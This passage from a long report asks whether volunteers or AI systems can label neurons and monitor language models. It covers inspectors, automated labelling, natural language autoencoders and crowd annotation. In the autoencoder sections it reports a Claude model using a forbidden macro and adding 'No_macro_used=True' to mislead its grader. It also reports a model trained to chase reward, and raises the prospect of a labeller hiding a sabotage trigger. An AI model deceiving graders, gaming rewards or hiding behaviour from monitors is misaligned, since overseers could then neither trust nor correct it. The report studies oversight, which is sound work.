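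The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. All three said in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is true without seeing what the investigation found. Either way, an employee who has read about the dismissals may decide to say less to METR. This matters because much of inspectors' advantage comes from asking questions. With OpenAI's list of approved contacts, some employees at least know that they may talk, but the company chooses who is on the list.

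A crowd reading activations doesn't depend on employees being candid, but it also would have no employees to question. Legal protection for employees who speak to inspectors would directly address their fear of doing so, as would a regulator with the power to interview staff in private.

### Too few inspectors, who know each other too well

METR has teams or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organisations have comparable experience. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have such a conflict.

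A crowd would help most with this problem, because most volunteers have never met anyone at Anthropic. Thousands of volunteers could also read far more than a team of six. But few would have the skills Anthropic asks of evaluators, including an understanding of how a safety test can go wrong. Training more inspectors and drawing them from universities, auditing firms and other countries would weaken the social ties while keeping the expertise. OpenAI's protocols already provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has also stressed the importance of repeatable tests, which would let a second team check the first team's work.

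With open-weight models, developers cannot refuse access or redact what volunteers write, so vetting the annotators would do little except reduce their number.

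## The case for letting AI systems do the labelling

Most of the labels on open-weight models already come from other AI systems, which are cheap to run and can start labelling a new model the day it comes out. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), on which many later methods build, also argued that as AI systems improve, their explanations of other systems should improve too.

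### How one model labels another

OpenAI's method takes three steps for each neuron. GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, reads passages in which the neuron fired strongly, along with the activation on each token, and writes a label. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It gets the label and a passage, without the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each token. Finally, software compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is their correlation:

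r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is the real activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and a bar marks the average over all tokens. A perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated guess scores about 0.

A neuron might give 3.2 on "Dallas" and zero on the other nine tokens of the Dallas sentence. A simulator given the label "cities in Texas" might predict 10 on "Dallas" and zero elsewhere. That prediction scores 1, because correlation does not depend on the scale of the numbers. A simulator given the label "US geography" might predict 10 on "capital", "state" and "Dallas" and zero elsewhere, which scores only 0.51.

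A stricter test would put the predicted activations into the model and see how much its output changes. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that this takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons got labels that scored 0.8 or more. The team also hired contractors to write labels, and these were better than GPT-4's.

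Even labels with high scores proved unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on new sentences. The neurons fired in 64% of the cases where their labels implied they should, and the labels covered only half of the cases where the neurons did fire. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

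This can happen because the scoring test used only the five passages in which the neuron fired most strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulator will make a mistake only if "2001" turns up, which is unlikely in so few passages, so the label can get a perfect score even though half of it is false.

### Labels that beat an expert's

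By 2024, automated labels could compete with an expert's. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Transluce labelled all 458,752 neurons of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each neuron, an AI system wrote 25 candidate labels for its positive activations and 25 for its negative ones, and a simulator selected the candidates that best predicted the neuron's activations.

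Comparing several candidate labels helps a great deal. In one example, the label "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, though someone who read only that label might well have believed it. Another label, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

Four experts also labelled neurons, and the highest scorer, one of the study's authors, labelled 100. The automated labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. But the expert wrote only about three candidate labels per neuron, and the simulator had been trained on labels written by a similar AI system. When Choi and colleagues repeated the scoring with a larger Llama model without that training, the gap was narrower, with averages of 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the expert's.

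That narrow win over one person is weak evidence about how a crowd would compare. Most volunteers would probably do worse than the best of four experts, but 25 volunteers would also produce 25 candidate labels, and a simulator could pick the best. The AI system was a version of GPT-4o-mini, a small model that current ones have long surpassed, so AI labelling would probably do better today.

The way researchers build a test can also produce high scores. In one common test, an AI scorer reads a label and a passage with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) studied 1,001 such tests of GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. Passages where the right answer was "no" had 3.6 marks on average, and the others had 1.9. Given how many marks the "no" passages had, a rule that only counted marks was 97% accurate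 without using the label. The AI scorers, which read the label, were 84% accurate. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, though the finding doesn't show that better labels get lower scores.

One label per neuron may also be too few. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to split each neuron's label into separate meanings. They found about five per neuron in the same Llama model, and two or three in small Gemma and Qwen models. These counts are hard to reconcile with the more recent claims that most neurons have one main function, although a neuron could have several minor functions as well.

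### What it costs to label a model

Choi and colleagues spent about $0.046 per neuron on labelling and scoring. At that price, labelling the 8.6 million neurons on Neuronpedia would cost about $400,000. Other methods are cheaper. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with a Llama model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

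Human labelling costs more than AI labelling, but not impossibly so. In tests, untrained annotators took 30 seconds per label, at a cost of $0.08. At those rates, having three people label each of the 8.6 million neurons would take 215,000 hours and cost $2.1 million. Ten thousand people could finish in under 22 hours each. Transluce's expert spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron and would have needed 516,000 hours, or about 250 working years, to label them all.

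Cost therefore doesn't rule out using a crowd to map a single model. It becomes a bigger obstacle when developers release new models every few months, because a company can rerun its labelling software overnight but can't count on ten thousand volunteers coming back.

### Turning activations into sentences

Neuron labels are a form of mapping. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, bring automated labelling closer to watching because they describe what a model is computing at one point in one text. They produced the plain-English descriptions that revealed Claude's unspoken suspicion of tests.

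The method uses three copies of a model:

1. The target model processes the text, and researchers record one of its activations.
2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the reproduction is close to the original. Nobody has to supply the right description, which is just as well, because nobody knows it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

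1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

Perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always guessing the mean scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure does not require the descriptions to be in readable English, and in some early runs they turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers now start by training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and they penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

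AI-written descriptions of model activations have already revealed behaviour that a safety team would want to know about. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". In descriptions of its activations, this line appeared as a way to mislead the grader. Anthropic also reports that descriptions suggested Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations.

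Anthropic also tested whether the method could expose a hidden motive. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from the system that grades its answers, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI investigator found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and less than 3% without them, so it still usually failed. AI systems both wrote and read the descriptions, so the test doesn't show how useful they would be to human readers.

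### Descriptions that identify without being true

The main problem with these descriptions is that many of their claims are invented. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek and colleagues checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. More than 75% of the claims in each autoencoder's descriptions were either unsupported or contradicted by the source text. For example, one passage said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description of a model's activation on that passage gave three other names.

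This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the judge compared each claim only with the text so far. A correct statement about what the model was about to write could count as unsupported. The descriptions still carry a lot of information. An AI judge that saw only a description could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even a false sentence can give the reconstructor enough information to rebuild an activation, because the reconstructor only needs to tell that activation apart from others. Similarly, the number on a cloakroom ticket identifies the right coat without describing it.

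*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "mouse" whenever an activation stood for a rabbit, and "rabbit" whenever it stood for a mouse. If the reconstructor made the opposite swap, the reconstructions would be exactly as good as before, but a person reading the descriptions would get the wrong animal every time.

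Denamganaï then tested how well an AI judge could use the descriptions of two open models, one from Qwen and one from Gemma. The judge had to rank a true account of a conversation above fluent false ones that differed in one or two claims. A score of 0% matches the result with a description of the wrong conversation, and 100% is a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it had the transcript itself.

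The transcript had an advantage in that test because it was enough to answer every question. In a second test, the question was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, and the transcript couldn't settle that. A simple detector found this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. This result is more worrying for monitoring, because the main reason to read activations is to find causes that don't show up in a transcript.

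Better training helps with some of these problems. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and accuracy rose substantially. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also found that Qwen3-8B could identify an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. But Claude Opus 4.8 read the essay and did much better than Qwen3-8B had with either source, so using a stronger model may be the simplest way to get more information from a text.

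Anthropic's researchers look for themes rather than relying on single claims, and they give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be true. They also try to confirm important findings by other means. These habits are reasonable for a specialist, but a volunteer might easily raise an alarm over one striking sentence.

### How much people can read

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours covers 120,000 words. If a company's models wrote a billion words of reasoning a day, reading all of it once would take more than 8,300 full-time readers. Reading a description of every token's activation, at about 500 tokens per description, would take more than four million readers.

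The billion is an assumption, but real projects reach totals of this size. Choi and colleagues report that labelling Llama's neurons took 595 million tokens of output. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 446 million words, or 3,700 days of reading for one person. A large crowd could read that much once, but this was a single project on a small model, and a company's models produce new text every day.

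Sampling reduces the load but still leaves a lot to read. To look for test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each transcript. A person would need about 75 minutes to read those 50 descriptions, so they could get through six transcripts a day. The researchers used an AI grader instead. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the AI grader 97% of the time.

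### Can the labeller be trusted?

Some mistakes are easy for anyone to spot when the label is shown next to the sentence. *When an LLM reads a sentence, what is really in its “brain”?*, a website that teaches people to check labels, shows a GPT-2 feature with the automated label "cats". The feature fires on the first three letters of "cataracts", in a sentence about eye surgery.

Errors that the labeller and the scorer share are harder to catch, and in OpenAI's method GPT-4 did both jobs. The real activations provide a check, because a label has to predict them to score well. However, two models could read the same words in a way that people don't. Choi and colleagues warn that a simulator may learn patterns that people can't interpret, and so give higher scores to labels that people find less useful. OpenAI's team tested for a similar problem and found that people preferred the labels with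 higher scores, which is some reassurance.

A labeller might also mislead on purpose. This is most worrying with natural language autoencoders, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model being examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may report honestly even if the original model wouldn't, since training rewards it for describing the activation as fully as possible. But this is speculative, because the reward doesn't depend on the description being true.

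Scoring might not expose a dishonest labeller either. Suppose a neuron responds to city names and also to one rare phrase that triggers sabotage. A label mentioning only the cities would score almost perfectly, for the same reason that "2000 and 2001" can. Using another company's model as the labeller would reduce the risk, unless that model had the same reason to leave the phrase out. But an honest human who saw only the usual passages would miss the phrase too.

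Transluce proposes having AI systems produce evidence that people can check. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a planned model that turns a question about another AI system into a short computer program. For instance, to find out whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests, the program would give it the same tasks with and without the words "SAFETY EVAL" and compare the quality of the answers. A person could run the program and see the result.

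This is better than asking people to believe a fluent sentence, but it still relies on AI systems. In Steinhardt's example, Claude writes the tasks and a Qwen model grades the answers. Someone also has to decide whether the program is a valid test of the question.

AI systems are still weak at some judgements of that kind. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and most models did little better than chance. Other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time.

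The human estimate is rough because, for each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score at random from researchers in a different discussion pair, so the two scores being compared could come from different people. In the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The test concerns research plans, not labels, but deciding which of a million odd features deserves a closer look probably takes similar judgement. The result supports keeping experts involved, but it does not show whether untrained volunteers would do better than the models.

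### What people would still check

Supporters of automated labelling can accept most of these objections and still let AI systems do the labelling, as long as people check a sample of the labels. Checking 1,000 labels at random gives the overall error rate to within about three percentage points, whether the full set has 100,000 labels or 8.6 million. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, budgeted about $2.20 to have three people check one label against 180 inputs. At that rate, checking 1,000 labels would cost about $2,200.

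Finding rare errors takes far more people. Suppose 86 of the 8.6 million labels hide something dangerous, or one in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, people would have to check about 300,000 labels. If three people each spent 30 seconds on every label, that would take 7,500 hours, or about eight months for a team of six inspectors. A thousand volunteers could do it in less than a day each, provided they could recognise a dangerous label.

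Besides making random checks, volunteers could write competing labels, but only for neurons whose AI-written explanations score poorly. OpenAI found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 couldn't explain, and these are likely to be among the low scorers. A nurse or a Quaker is more likely to add something by labelling these neurons than by confirming again that a neuron responds to commas.

Automated monitoring leaves a crowd much less to do. If software flagged one word in 10,000 out of a billion, one person could read everything it flagged in a day. Finding what the software misses is harder. Reading a random 1% of the remaining text would occupy about 83 full-time readers for a day, and they would have only a 1% chance of seeing any given passage the software should have flagged.

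## Can untrained people tell what part of a model does?

A volunteer can check the label an AI system gives a neuron or feature only if she can work out for herself what that part responds to. Volunteers have tried this in a game, and paid workers have tried it in experiments, mostly on image models. These efforts tested whether people can map what the parts of a model do. A few studies from 2025 come closer to testing whether people can monitor a model, because they measured how well people follow its written reasoning. Their results are less encouraging.

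### Ten thousand labels from a game

In the Neuronpedia game, a player voted for a label already on the screen or wrote her own, which an AI model then scored. Lin later turned the game into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and a shop. Players wrote labels in "Explain Mode" and checked existing ones in "Dig Mode", where they earned "Bones" to spend on hats for their character and its pet.

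Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's, according to Lin. The share had been slightly over half in the trial version, after about 3,000 explanations. Taken at face value, these results suggest that amateurs matched the best AI model of the time at this task.

But players would also have beaten GPT-4 about half the time if the scoring model had assigned scores at random, so the result is only as reliable as the scores. Lin knew of a flaw in them. If a neuron fires on "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best label is "cat with a color before it", but the scoring model often gave a higher score to "the word 'cat'". A player who noticed the colors could therefore lose to one who missed them.

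GPT-4's labels were also easy to beat, since most of those it wrote in OpenAI's own study scored poorly. Players who liked GPT-4's label could vote for it instead of writing their own, so they probably wrote new labels mainly where GPT-4's looked wrong. They could also start from GPT-4's wording and improve it, which is easier than labelling a neuron from scratch.

The figure counts single explanations, but a labelling project needs only the best one for each neuron, which favours the players. If three players each had an independent 50% chance of beating GPT-4, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Their chances would not be independent, though, because some neurons baffle everyone. One visitor who was building a similar tool was shown a neuron that the AI had labelled "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings". The label clearly didn't fit, but he couldn't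 think of a better one. He suspected that nobody could without seeing what the neuron receives from the rest of the model and what it passes on.

Other players found the work easier. One thought most neurons had a plausible interpretation, usually something minor such as a conjunction or the second part of a word. Another, who had simply played a lot, gave newcomers the useful advice to look for exact keywords and turns of phrase, since the AI's suggestions tended to be vague topics. But a plausible label can still be wrong. Dig Mode might have provided a human check on the scores, but Lin had not yet connected its results to the scores at the game's full release.

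Lin closed the game in early 2024 but did not blame the players. He had hoped to use their labels to train AI models to explain neurons accurately, which would have made the players unnecessary if it had fully succeeded. He decided that the game served only "one facet of a specific research question" and, under the direction of the researcher Joseph Bloom, turned the site into a service for researchers. The players' 10,000 labels would make up 0.02% of the 50 million explanations the site held by March 2025.

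### Who wrote the 1.3 million?

Neuronpedia has announced 1.3 million "community explanations", about 130 times as many as the game collected. If people wrote them, this would be by far the larger test of public labelling. The name leaves that unclear, because researchers can also contribute labels that their software wrote. Outside groups supply much of the site's material in bulk, and the release list on its home page includes contributions from Alibaba, EleutherAI and the MIT Media Lab.

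Neuronpedia tags explanations with the AI model that generated them. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, generated a recent one on its *oai_token-act-pair* page, which collects explanations made with OpenAI's method. It reads "the neuron is looking for information about share certificates and ownership documentation".

People would have needed about 10,800 hours to write 1.3 million labels at 30 seconds each. A large crowd could do that, but a game with prizes and leaderboards took months to collect 10,000 labels. AI more likely wrote the 1.3 million labels, and without a record of human authors, that number isn't evidence of what people can do.

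### Strangers looking at pictures

Researchers were paying crowdworkers to label neurons in image models before Neuronpedia existed. Pictures suit untrained annotators because people can see that fifteen photographs all contain wheels without knowing how the model works.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) used such labels to build MILAN, an early system for automated labelling. For each neuron, the researchers selected the images that activated it most strongly and highlighted the regions responsible. Three workers, who had each passed a qualification test, described in their own words what the regions had in common. MILAN learned from these descriptions and then labelled neurons that no person had looked at.

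People often describe a set of pictures in general terms, and a system that copied them too closely would call half the neurons in a model "animals". MILAN therefore chooses the description *d* with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of highlighted regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions as *d*, p(d) is the probability of that description across all regions, and λ sets how heavily to penalise common descriptions. Suppose people would call a set of regions "animals" 30% of the time and "dog faces" 10% of the time, but use those phrases for 10% and 0.5% of all regions. With λ set to 1 and natural logarithms, "animals" scores 1.1 and "dog faces" scores 3.0, so MILAN picks "dog faces".

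The human labels were good enough to be useful. With MILAN, the researchers found neurons that responded to human faces in models trained on photographs with the faces blurred, which an auditor would want to know. But they judged MILAN against the workers' descriptions, so the study doesn't show how often the workers were right. For example, three workers can agree that a neuron responds to dogs when it actually responds to fur.

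Asking people to predict how neurons will respond to new images is a fairer test of understanding. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed people example images and asked which of two new images would strongly activate a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images, which software generates to activate the neurons as strongly as possible. Photographs worked better for both lay people and experts.

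That is an impressive result for people who had never studied a neural network, but the researchers designed the task to bring out the participants' best performance. Someone who sees nine photographs of dogs can pick the new dog photograph without knowing whether the neurons respond to snouts, fur or the grass under the dogs.

Many of the same researchers then made the task harder. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues covered a patch of an image and asked people to predict how this would affect a neuron's activation. Participants with no examples to learn from were right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 68%, and other kinds of examples, including photographs, raised it to 66% or 67%, so the examples eliminated at most a fifth of the errors. People could tell which images strongly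 activated a neuron, but they were much worse at identifying which part of the image mattered, as they would need to do to write a good label.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 120,000 crowdsourced responses about some 760 units of nine image models. None of the newer, better models was easier for people to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014.

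Patterns are harder to see in text than in pictures, because a reader has to keep many passages in mind. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable the neurons and features of a small language model were. The workers rated features higher than neurons, especially features that contributed to the behaviour the researchers were studying. This supports giving volunteers features to label, but a rating records only whether someone thinks she sees a pattern. People also make mistakes when checking finished labels, and Oikarinen's paid raters made errors about 13% of the time.

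Specialists can struggle to interpret neurons too. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared neurons with features in a tiny language model, and a member of the team scored a sample by hand. He couldn't form any hypothesis about what the median neuron meant, but he had a confident and specific one for the median feature. The Neuronpedia players who found most neurons easy may have accepted weaker explanations.

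### Is there one right label to find?

Annotators who label the same neuron differently can all be right if the neuron has several unrelated meanings, but if it has only one, their disagreement suggests that someone made a mistake. In late 2026, Goodfire and two researchers at Anthropic argued that neurons with several unrelated meanings are much rarer than they seem, although researchers had assumed for years that they were common.

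Part of the disagreement comes from how each side counts. Liu and colleagues, who found about five meanings per neuron in a Llama model, broke down what activates a neuron and grouped the results by meaning. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output, then counted firings that play the same role as one "mode". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.

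Both counts can be right about the same neuron. An annotator who saw only the prompts that activate the "John" neuron would report two unrelated subjects, password cracking and the Bible, while one who saw its output would write "John". Tigges and colleagues accept that the number of meanings can depend on what one treats as a single concept, and that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", with several unrelated meanings however one counts.

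A public project that judges annotators by how often they agree could mark down a correct one. One of Goodfire's examples is a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "tornado" mode. If ten volunteers saw only the passages that activate it most strongly, all ten would probably write "Colorado". Their agreement would show that they had read the passages correctly, but their label would still be incomplete. Another volunteer who saw a tornado passage and added "tornado" to the label would appear to be wrong.

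Annotators usually see only the strongest activations, and some evidence supports this practice. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token, leaving out the part of the model that is always active, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But this is an average over ordinary text. It could change little even if the model completely lost a rare behaviour of the kind safety projects look for.

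When inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to the largest Gemma 3 model, the model still needed 21.5% of its neurons for each token. Someone could label each of those neurons correctly without knowing how they work together.

When Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off, they similarly found that they usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, which suggests that a person could interpret them. But a volunteer who found a neuron that promotes "Austin" shouldn't conclude that the model depends on it to name the capital of Texas, since other neurons may promote the same answer. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so annotators wouldn't have to learn to interpret each layer separately.

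None of this shows that untrained people could write the labels. Goodfire's descriptions came from AI agents that ran experiments on each neuron, which gave them far more information than a volunteer would get from reading twenty passages. To test a description, the researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

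Experts and crowds have also reached different conclusions about image models. Cammarata argues that GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, gave the field a misleading picture because design flaws made its last layers incoherent. He says that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret with ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data. But crowdworkers in Zimmermann and colleagues' study found none of the newer models tested any easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The two studies used different models, layers and tools, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Cammarata has also studied neurons for years, so he may find them easier to interpret than someone seeing one for the first time would.

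### Following a chain of thought

Anyone can read a chain of thought, but people tend to read it like another person's explanation, in which each step follows from the one before.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers could tell which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They determined the right answers by changing the text and measuring the effect on the later step. Participants asked to pick the step that made the difference were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

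Pooling their answers didn't solve the problem. Even when participants largely agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. Voting cancels out independent mistakes, but these participants shared the same mistaken idea of how the text worked, so adding more of them would probably have made the crowd more certain but no more accurate.

Volunteers don't always need this skill. If an agent writes that it will delete the tests because it cannot pass them, a volunteer can flag the sentence without knowing which earlier step led to it. Levy and colleagues' result is a bigger problem for diagnosis, such as deciding whether a model refused a request because of a safety rule or because it misread the question.

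People do better at finding mistakes in an argument. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 participants reasoning to check for errors. Participants detected 73.5% of the errors with an ordinary chain of thought and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the same kind of reasoning. A better display costs little compared with training thousands of volunteers, so a public scheme should probably start there. But it may not help people catch a model that is hiding something, because the reasoning the model writes may contain no errors.

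The reasoning that helps a model most may also be the hardest to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on several kinds of reasoning text and asked 100 people to rate how interpretable each kind was. Models trained on the raw reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, performed best, but participants rated that reasoning the least interpretable. They found summaries and after-the-fact explanations easier to follow. A company could show volunteers summaries instead, but they would then be overseeing only what the summaries included.

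Specialists also find some model reasoning puzzling. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in strange ways in its chain of thought. Someone who had read thousands of these texts might learn what the model tended to mean by such words. A newcomer would be more likely to assume the dictionary meanings and wouldn't notice the mistake.

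### Reading descriptions of activations

Plain-English descriptions of activations are at least as easy to misread, because many of their claims are invented and an untrained reader has no obvious way to tell which ones to believe. Volunteers could learn to look for recurring themes, as Anthropic's researchers do, but they would need training.

AI systems did most of the reading in the main tests of these descriptions, so the results provide little evidence about lay readers. Anyone can try the public demonstration on Neuronpedia, but visitors have no correct answers to check their understanding against.

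One test could repeat Anthropic's hidden-motive experiment with volunteers in place of the AI investigator, giving the descriptions to only some of them. The volunteers would also need to examine models with no planted motive, because people who expect to find something suspicious in a hundred pages of partly invented text will usually find it.

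## Can wrong and hostile answers be filtered out?

People who check labels or flag suspicious passages will make honest mistakes, and some may lie. Crowdsourcing projects usually start by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. Oikarinen, whose paid raters checked labels for neurons in image models, estimated that a single rater was wrong about 23% of the time, revised from 13% in an earlier draft. If raters make mistakes independently at the higher rate, the majority answer is wrong about one time in seven with three raters and about one time in 29 with nine.

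Majority voting works only when several people are likely to give the same answer, as *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) explains. It therefore suits a question such as "Does this passage fit the label?" better than a request to write a label. It also gives a careful annotator's answer the same weight as a random click.

### Finding out whom to trust

A project can mix in test items whose answers it already knows and drop people who do badly on them. The pass mark is hard to set. If annotators must get at least eight out of ten yes-or-no items right, only about 5% of people who guess will pass, but about 41% of people who are right 77% of the time will fail.

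Test questions with known answers are also scarce. A mapping project could use neurons that specialists have already studied, and a monitoring project could use models deliberately trained to misbehave, like the version of Claude that put chocolate in every recipe. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of research on crowd work, describes attempts to cope with this shortage when one person runs many accounts. Someone with fifty accounts sees fifty sets of test questions and can learn to recognise the ones that repeat.

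In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each annotator is without any known answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video clips, sets it out in four steps:

1. Use everyone's votes to estimate the right answer to each item.
2. Compare each annotator's votes with those answers to estimate how often she makes each kind of mistake.
3. Estimate the right answers again, taking these error rates into account.
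4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or the set number of rounds is up.

Suppose a careful annotator flags 90% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones. Her "yes" multiplies the odds that a case is real by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Two careless annotators each flag 60% of real cases and 40% of harmless ones, so a "no" from either multiplies the odds by 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or two-thirds. If the careful annotator says yes and both careless ones say no, the odds still rise eightfold, even though a majority vote would have marked the case harmless.

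*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this method in a simulation where some annotators were hostile. It recovered the right answer six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The gain was largest, at 8.7 to 10.8 points, when annotators missed real cases more often than they raised false alarms, as people watching for something rare probably would. A simpler scheme, which gave each annotator a single reliability score, did no better than majority voting when each item had three votes.

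### A cheaper way to check labels

Oikarinen's study concerns mapping, specifically how to check labels that software has written for neurons. Each rater saw a label and 15 images, and picked the images that showed what the label described. The aim was to compare the raters' choices with the neuron's activations across a whole collection of images, including images that barely activate it. Checking one label against all 50,000 images would cost about $600.

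Most of those images are uninformative. For the label "mountain goat", a random sample of 180 images might not contain any goats. The researchers used SigLIP, an image model that takes little compute to run, to estimate which images contained the concept, and favoured the images likely to affect the result most. They still drew some images at random, in case SigLIP had missed something. They corrected for the uneven sampling by giving less weight to images that were more likely to be picked, so an image that was 20 times as likely as usual to be picked counted a twentieth as much. This sampling method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

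To combine the ratings, they used Bayes' rule:

P(present | ratings) = P(ratings | present) × P(present) ÷ [P(ratings | present) × P(present) + P(ratings | absent) × P(absent)]

P(present) is the probability that the concept is in the image before anyone has rated it. The researchers either set it at 5% for every image or used SigLIP's estimate. The rule weighs the ratings against that starting probability and cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third.

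Together, the two techniques cut costs by a factor of about 40. The final study tested 1,000 neuron-label pairs, using 180 images and three raters for each, and cost $2,160 instead of an estimated $90,000. The earlier draft used half as many images and two raters, and reported a drop from $108,000 to $720. The researchers tested the approach on images whose content they already knew, using 600 images for each of ten neurons and nine raters per image.

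The price is low enough for a public project to check a large sample of its labels. But most of the saving depends on having an AI system that already recognises what the raters are looking for. For concepts that SigLIP could identify almost perfectly, guided sampling cut the average error from about 68% to 9%. When SigLIP did little better than chance, the error stayed at about 27%. Guided sampling would probably help just as little with a hidden motive that no existing detector can recognise. SigLIP alone had an error only about 15% higher than the human study's, so the raters improved accuracy only modestly.

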